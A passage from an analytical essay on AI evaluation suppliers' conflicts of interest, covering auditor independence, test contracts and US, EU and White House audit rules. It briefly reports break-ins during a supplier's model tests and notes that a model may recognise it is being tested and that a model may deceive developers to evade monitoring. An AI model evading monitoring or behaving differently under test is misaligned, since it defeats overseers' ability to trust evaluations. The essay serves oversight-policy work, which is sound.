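A harder decision is whether to sell training data to a lab whose models the company also tests. The company then has a reason to be lenient with a big customer, and it may also be judging its own work, because the model was trained on tasks the company wrote.

Accountants have had this problem too. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed US companies they audit.

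An AI supplier could adopt a similar rule and sell each lab either tests or training material. The supplier in the earlier example earned $100,000 from testing and $2 million from environments. If it kept only the testing, it would lose 95% of its income from that lab, and a rival that did both could afford to hire more people. Few founders will do this alone, which is a good argument for a law that applies to all suppliers.

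A founder can negotiate publication rights before the test starts, when nobody knows whether the result will embarrass the lab. The contract might give the lab 30 days to remove trade secrets from a report, and let the tester disclose that the lab removed something or withdrew. This would address the silent withdrawals that METR's pilot allowed. The contract could also let a supplier publish how many customers a fault in its systems had affected, without naming them. That would have let Irregular correct the impression that only three labs were involved while keeping Google's name confidential.

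A lab can refuse these terms and hire someone else, unless the company has the only good test of its kind.

### Can a company's structure limit its incentives?

Public-benefit status legally protects directors who put a public purpose ahead of some profit, for example by refusing a harmful contract, but it doesn't oblige them to turn down any particular contract. In Delaware, where many US startups incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose, and they may be the investors who want faster growth. The status therefore does little to restrain a board that is willing to accept a harmful contract.

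The proposal under *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* to sell someone an option to buy the company for $1 billion is meant to change what the owners want, but a lot depends on the price. An option at $1 billion would change nothing in the earlier choice between a certain $20 million from honesty tests and a 5% chance of $1 billion from general environments, because the successful company is worth no more than that. At $300 million, the risky plan is worth

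0.05 × $300 million = $15 million

The owners would then prefer the honesty tests. Any price below $400 million would have this effect, but many venture investors would refuse to fund a company with such a low ceiling.

Another commenter compared the option to OpenAI's profit cap. The proposer replied that the two were opposites, because the cap had encouraged OpenAI to reach it. Under a cap of 100 times the original stake, an investor who put in $10 million gains from every increase in the payout up to $1 billion. But the owners of a company with a $1 billion option also gain from every increase in its value up to that price, so the two are more alike than the proposer suggested.

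The option has the advantage of being harder to cancel than a cap. OpenAI dropped its cap when it restructured in 2025, but a company that had sold an option would need the holder's agreement to cancel it, and the holder would probably want a lot of money. However, the holder gains from all growth above the price, so it should have no say in running the company.

Owners might also avoid the option by selling a licence and the right to hire their staff, as Mechanize discussed with Google, rather than selling the company. They could then pay themselves the fee as a dividend and leave the option holder with a company that had lost its best engineers. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover licences and dividends as well as shares.

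### What labs can demand as buyers

A lab that can't give Irregular more than the usual two or three days before a release could still pay it to spend the next month reviewing the records. Such a review might have found the January intrusion in February.

Labs and testers also need a written description of each test, stating what the model can reach, what its instructions are, who watches the logs and who can stop a run. Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing on these details with customers. Someone must also check the machines, because a written description can be wrong. Anthropic's instructions, for instance, wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. To check for this, a small program inside the test environment could try every few minutes to contact a server that the lab owns. If a message arrives, the environment is open to the internet and the run should stop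 automatically.

Irregular also plans to recheck its invented company names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching web address since the last one. It could avoid the problem by registering the addresses itself, usually for a few dollars a year. Addresses ending in .test are safer still, because internet standards reserve that ending and no company can own one, but a model might notice the ending and realise it is being tested. The connection check matters more than these precautions, because the invented name explains only some of the intrusions.

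After an accident, organisations need to share evidence quickly without exposing confidential material. Irregular proposes agreeing in advance how to share records such as model transcripts. Contracts could also set deadlines for warning victims and other customers. Irregular warned OpenAI quickly, but a supplier afraid of losing a customer might wait much longer.

A lab that buys an honesty environment should find out whether it works. It could hold back part of the price, perhaps $60,000 of $300,000, until an independent tester has compared copies of a model trained with and without the environment. The tester should not sell environments itself, and it should write new test situations and keep them from the supplier. Otherwise, the supplier could build an environment that only teaches the model to pass that test. The comparison is expensive, but labs could share the results, so one trial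 might save several of them from buying a product that doesn't work.

### Illinois will require audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these companies must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York require such companies only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

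The lab chooses and pays the auditor, but the Act prohibits fees that depend on the findings and prohibits either company from having a financial interest in the other. It doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the auditor would presumably count, but it is unclear whether buying $2 million of training environments from the auditor would. The auditor must report its staff's conflicts of interest and how it manages them.

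The audit covers the lab's compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. The auditor doesn't have to test any models. The lab writes its own framework, and the auditor checks whether the lab has followed it, so a lab that promises little has an easier audit. However, the Act lists ten subjects that every framework must address, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

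An auditor could still discover that a lab skipped a test it had promised. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the lab's published material, although the lab may forbid copying or note-taking. The lab must publish the audit report within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, a stricter rule than the one in METR's pilot.

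The fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Anthropic spent about $1 million every half hour on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A large lab would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The Act's rules on reporting incidents would probably not have applied to the break-ins during Irregular's tests. Labs must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most kinds involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Act does not require suppliers to report incidents, even those they discover first.

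### California regulates the auditors

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate auditors but don't require any lab to hire one. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may carry out certain audits of compliance with state law from January 1, 2029. These auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have any business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the lab within the previous 12 months. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

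These rules are stricter than Illinois's, and a supplier that had sold a lab $2 million of environments would have trouble meeting them. But they cover audits of whether a lab's controls comply with state law. Irregular's tests of hacking skill and Apollo's tests of deception are probably not audits in this sense, so suppliers could continue that work without registering.

The second law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a state credential as "independent verification organizations". They must show expertise in assessing AI risks and report each year on funding that could affect their independence. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its model, having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives labs a reason to buy audits, but they may look for the cheapest approval that a court would take seriously.

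An executive order later that month brought much of this work forward. The state must publish its requirements for the credential by May 1, 2027, and open the register of auditors the same year.

### Europe and the White House

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but labs can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Labs that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives labs less reason to help new ones get started. The Act's underlying duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

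In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether their controls and monitoring operate as intended. A committee of each company's board would receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The accord is also voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company could hire an undemanding auditor without breaking the law.

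| Measure | Are outside checks compulsory? | Who chooses and pays? | What counts as independence? | When do duties begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The lab | No financial interest either way, and no fee that depends on results | January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | The audited company | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no review of the auditor's own work | January 1, 2029, with a register in 2027 |
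| California SB 813 | No | The audited company | The state's criteria, due by May 2027 | After the state approves the first auditors |
| EU code | For labs that sign, with exceptions | The lab | External, independent and qualified | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| White House accord | No, voluntary | The lab | External and independent, with no common standard | No legal duty |

### Are there enough testers?

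Under all five measures, the lab can choose who checks it. In November 2026, a panel of experts advising California's governor recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel would also have the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who lack independence or skill. In October, Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs.

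Having the state assign auditors works only if the auditors are good. Suppose five auditors would detect a serious problem with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A lab that wants an easy audit picks the 10% auditor. If the state instead assigns one of the five at random, the average chance of detection rises from 10% to 50%.

If one auditor has a 90% chance of finding the problem and the other four have 10% each, random assignment gives an average chance of only 26%. This is still better than letting a careless lab choose, but a lab that wanted to find the problem would have hired the best auditor and had a 90% chance. California would therefore need to set a demanding standard for licences before it began assigning auditors.

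The shortage of testers depends on how much testing the law requires. If eight companies need one audit a year, a few organisations could probably manage. But if each company releases six models a year and each model needs tests in four areas, there would be 192 tests a year, and four capable organisations would each have to complete almost one a week. A government that required all these tests at once would either delay many releases or get a lot of superficial reports. It could instead start with the most capable models and extend the requirement as more people learn to do the work.

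Illinois accepts auditors that have employed or contracted with experts in frontier-model safety. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market, which would help with the shortage of auditors. But a firm could meet the requirement with only a few experts, and it might compete mainly on price.

Licences can discourage careless approval if someone checks the auditors' work. Suppose an auditor saves $300,000 by doing a careless audit, and its licence is worth $5 million in future profits. Carelessness stops paying once the chance of losing the licence exceeds

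$300,000 / $5 million = 6%

A government team could repeat a small random sample of the audits. It would need some experts of its own, but far fewer than to audit every lab. Gujarat's reform combined such checks with a central payment pool. California's panel instead proposes a surcharge on audit fees to help fund CalCompute, the state's planned public cloud computing service. This would make audits more expensive without paying for any checks on the auditors.

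### Deeper audits and evaluators inside labs

Brundage and colleagues (2026) want audits to go well beyond checking a lab's paperwork. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the lab tries to deceive the auditor. With these levels, the public could at least tell how much assurance an approval provided.

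*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Gillian Hadfield later served on California's panel. Competition between regulators might produce better and cheaper testing methods, but labs would also prefer the least demanding regulator, so the proposal relies on the government to withdraw licences from regulators that are too lenient.

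In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a lab could watch tests as they run, look through old records and notice when the lab drops a test that gave an unwelcome result. They also don't have to wait for the lab to hand over a finished model two or three days before a deadline.

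But an embedded evaluator depends on the lab for access every day, and may come to see the lab's staff as colleagues. If the lab can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator has the same reason to be agreeable as METR had in its pilot. A fixed term would help, as would a right to publish the reasons for leaving early. Embedding would also make the shortage worse, because a team that works full-time at one lab can't test models at the others.

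California is considering going further than these promises. Its panel wants companies to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It also wants to cut the time limit for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The whistleblower change could protect people at suppliers, who may see a dangerous result before anyone else outside the lab but whose employer depends on the lab's business. These are only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them until they returned on December 7.
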